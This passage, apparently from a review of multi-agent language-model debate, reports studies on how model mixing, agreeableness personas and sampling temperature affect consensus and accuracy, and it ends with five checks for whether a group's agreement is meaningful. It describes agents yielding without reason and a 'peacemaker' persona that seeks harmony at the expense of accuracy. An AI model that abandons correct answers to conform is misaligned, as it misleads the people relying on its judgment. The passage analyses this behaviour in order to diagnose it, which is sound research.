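If copies of a model agree because they share leanings, mixing models should preserve more disagreement. In the political debates of Pitre and colleagues, mixed groups converged more gradually, with a balance score of 0.20 compared with 0.12 for groups of copies (higher scores mean less sudden or erratic convergence). But the agents in mixed groups were less satisfied with the outcome. These results suggest that shared leanings are part of why copies agree, though probably not the whole reason. In the mixed-play debates of Ko and Geiping, different models also changed each other's tone.

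The effect on accuracy is smaller. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, compared groups of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents that debated for five rounds:

| Group | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Better single model (Qwen) | 66.5% | 85.5% |
| Two Qwen | 66.6% | 83.6% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8% | 81.0% |
| Two Llama | 62.0% | 83.7% |
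| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| Three Llama | 65.2% | 84.5% |

Replacing one of three Qwen agents with a Llama agent raised accuracy by less than one point, which could be chance. On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair did worse than either pair made up of two copies of the same model. Some of the improvement from one agent to three may come from having three votes rather than from debate, since the table has no group that voted without debating.

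The paper's "disagreement collapse rate" counts groups that still disagree after five rounds as collapses. It covers questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right, and it treats every case that doesn't end with all agents on the correct answer as a collapse.

Yao and colleagues then varied how agreeable each debater was. Their eight instructions ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Over 45 combinations for two Qwen agents, accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 81.98%, with two peacemakers, to 83.87%. The best combination beat uncontrolled debate by about 0.25 points but was still worse than a single Qwen agent. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the team picked the best of 45 results.

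The paper recommends combining peacemakers with troublemakers, so that agents can resist errors and still accept corrections. The aim is sensible, but the evidence for this mix is uneven. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, pairing two troublemakers worked best.

A later approach gives less influence to agents that change their stance abruptly without new evidence. This targets yielding without a reason more directly than a general instruction to be disagreeable does. However, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026), such methods assume that the agents are about equally capable, and they struggle when a weak model faces a much stronger one.

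### Adding randomness

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) varied it in a task from qualitative research, where people label passages of text with codes from a fixed list. Two agents labelled 579 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions, first separately and then in discussion. If they still disagreed, a third agent decided. The team tested six open models, three temperatures and six pairings of neutral, assertive and empathetic personas.

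Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the odds of agreement before discussion by 41–93%, depending on the model. In five models, it also made the agents more likely to still disagree at the end, while agents using the sixth almost always reached agreement. Pairing agents with different personas reduced initial agreement in four models but had no significant effect on whether the agents eventually agreed.

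Neither change reliably improved accuracy. Of 70 statistically reliable differences between single agents and groups, 65 favoured the single agent. However, the accuracy measure may reveal little, because each of the eight codes applied to only 7.6% of excerpts on average. An agent that never assigned any code would match the human labels about 92% of the time, which is higher than the 82–90% the models scored.

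The extra disagreement at higher temperatures probably wasn't reasoned. Much of it existed before the agents read each other's labels, and a higher temperature adds variation but no information. People who read 150 discussions from one model found that agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns. More initial variety can even lead to more yielding, as Bertalanič and Fortuna found when they raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7.

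### Checking a system before use

Five checks can help a team find out whether agreement in its own system means anything:

1. Run a no-discussion control with the same agents, personas and number of answers, and compare both its dispersion and its final average with those of the discussion.
2. Negate the question. If a group endorses both "The city should build the road" and "The city should not build the road", disregard its verdict.
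3. Reverse the starting majority, for example from 70% in favour to 70% against. If both groups end in favour, the model's leaning outweighs the views the team assigned. In the colour game, Llama-3-8B agents that could message their neighbours always formed their largest group around red, although half of them preferred blue. A test that gave red the majority every time could have mistaken this bias for majority-following.
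4. Repeat the runs with a second model and the same instructions. If the result changes, it is a finding about the model and shouldn't be presented as a forecast of how people would behave.
5. Score stance and tone separately, using a questionnaire that the other agents can't see for stance and a different instrument for the warmth of the messages.

Testing two wordings, two starting majorities and two models, each with and without discussion, gives 16 combinations, or 80 runs at five runs per combination. A team that can't do all 80 could start with the no-discussion control, which uses fewer tokens because the agents don't read each other's messages.
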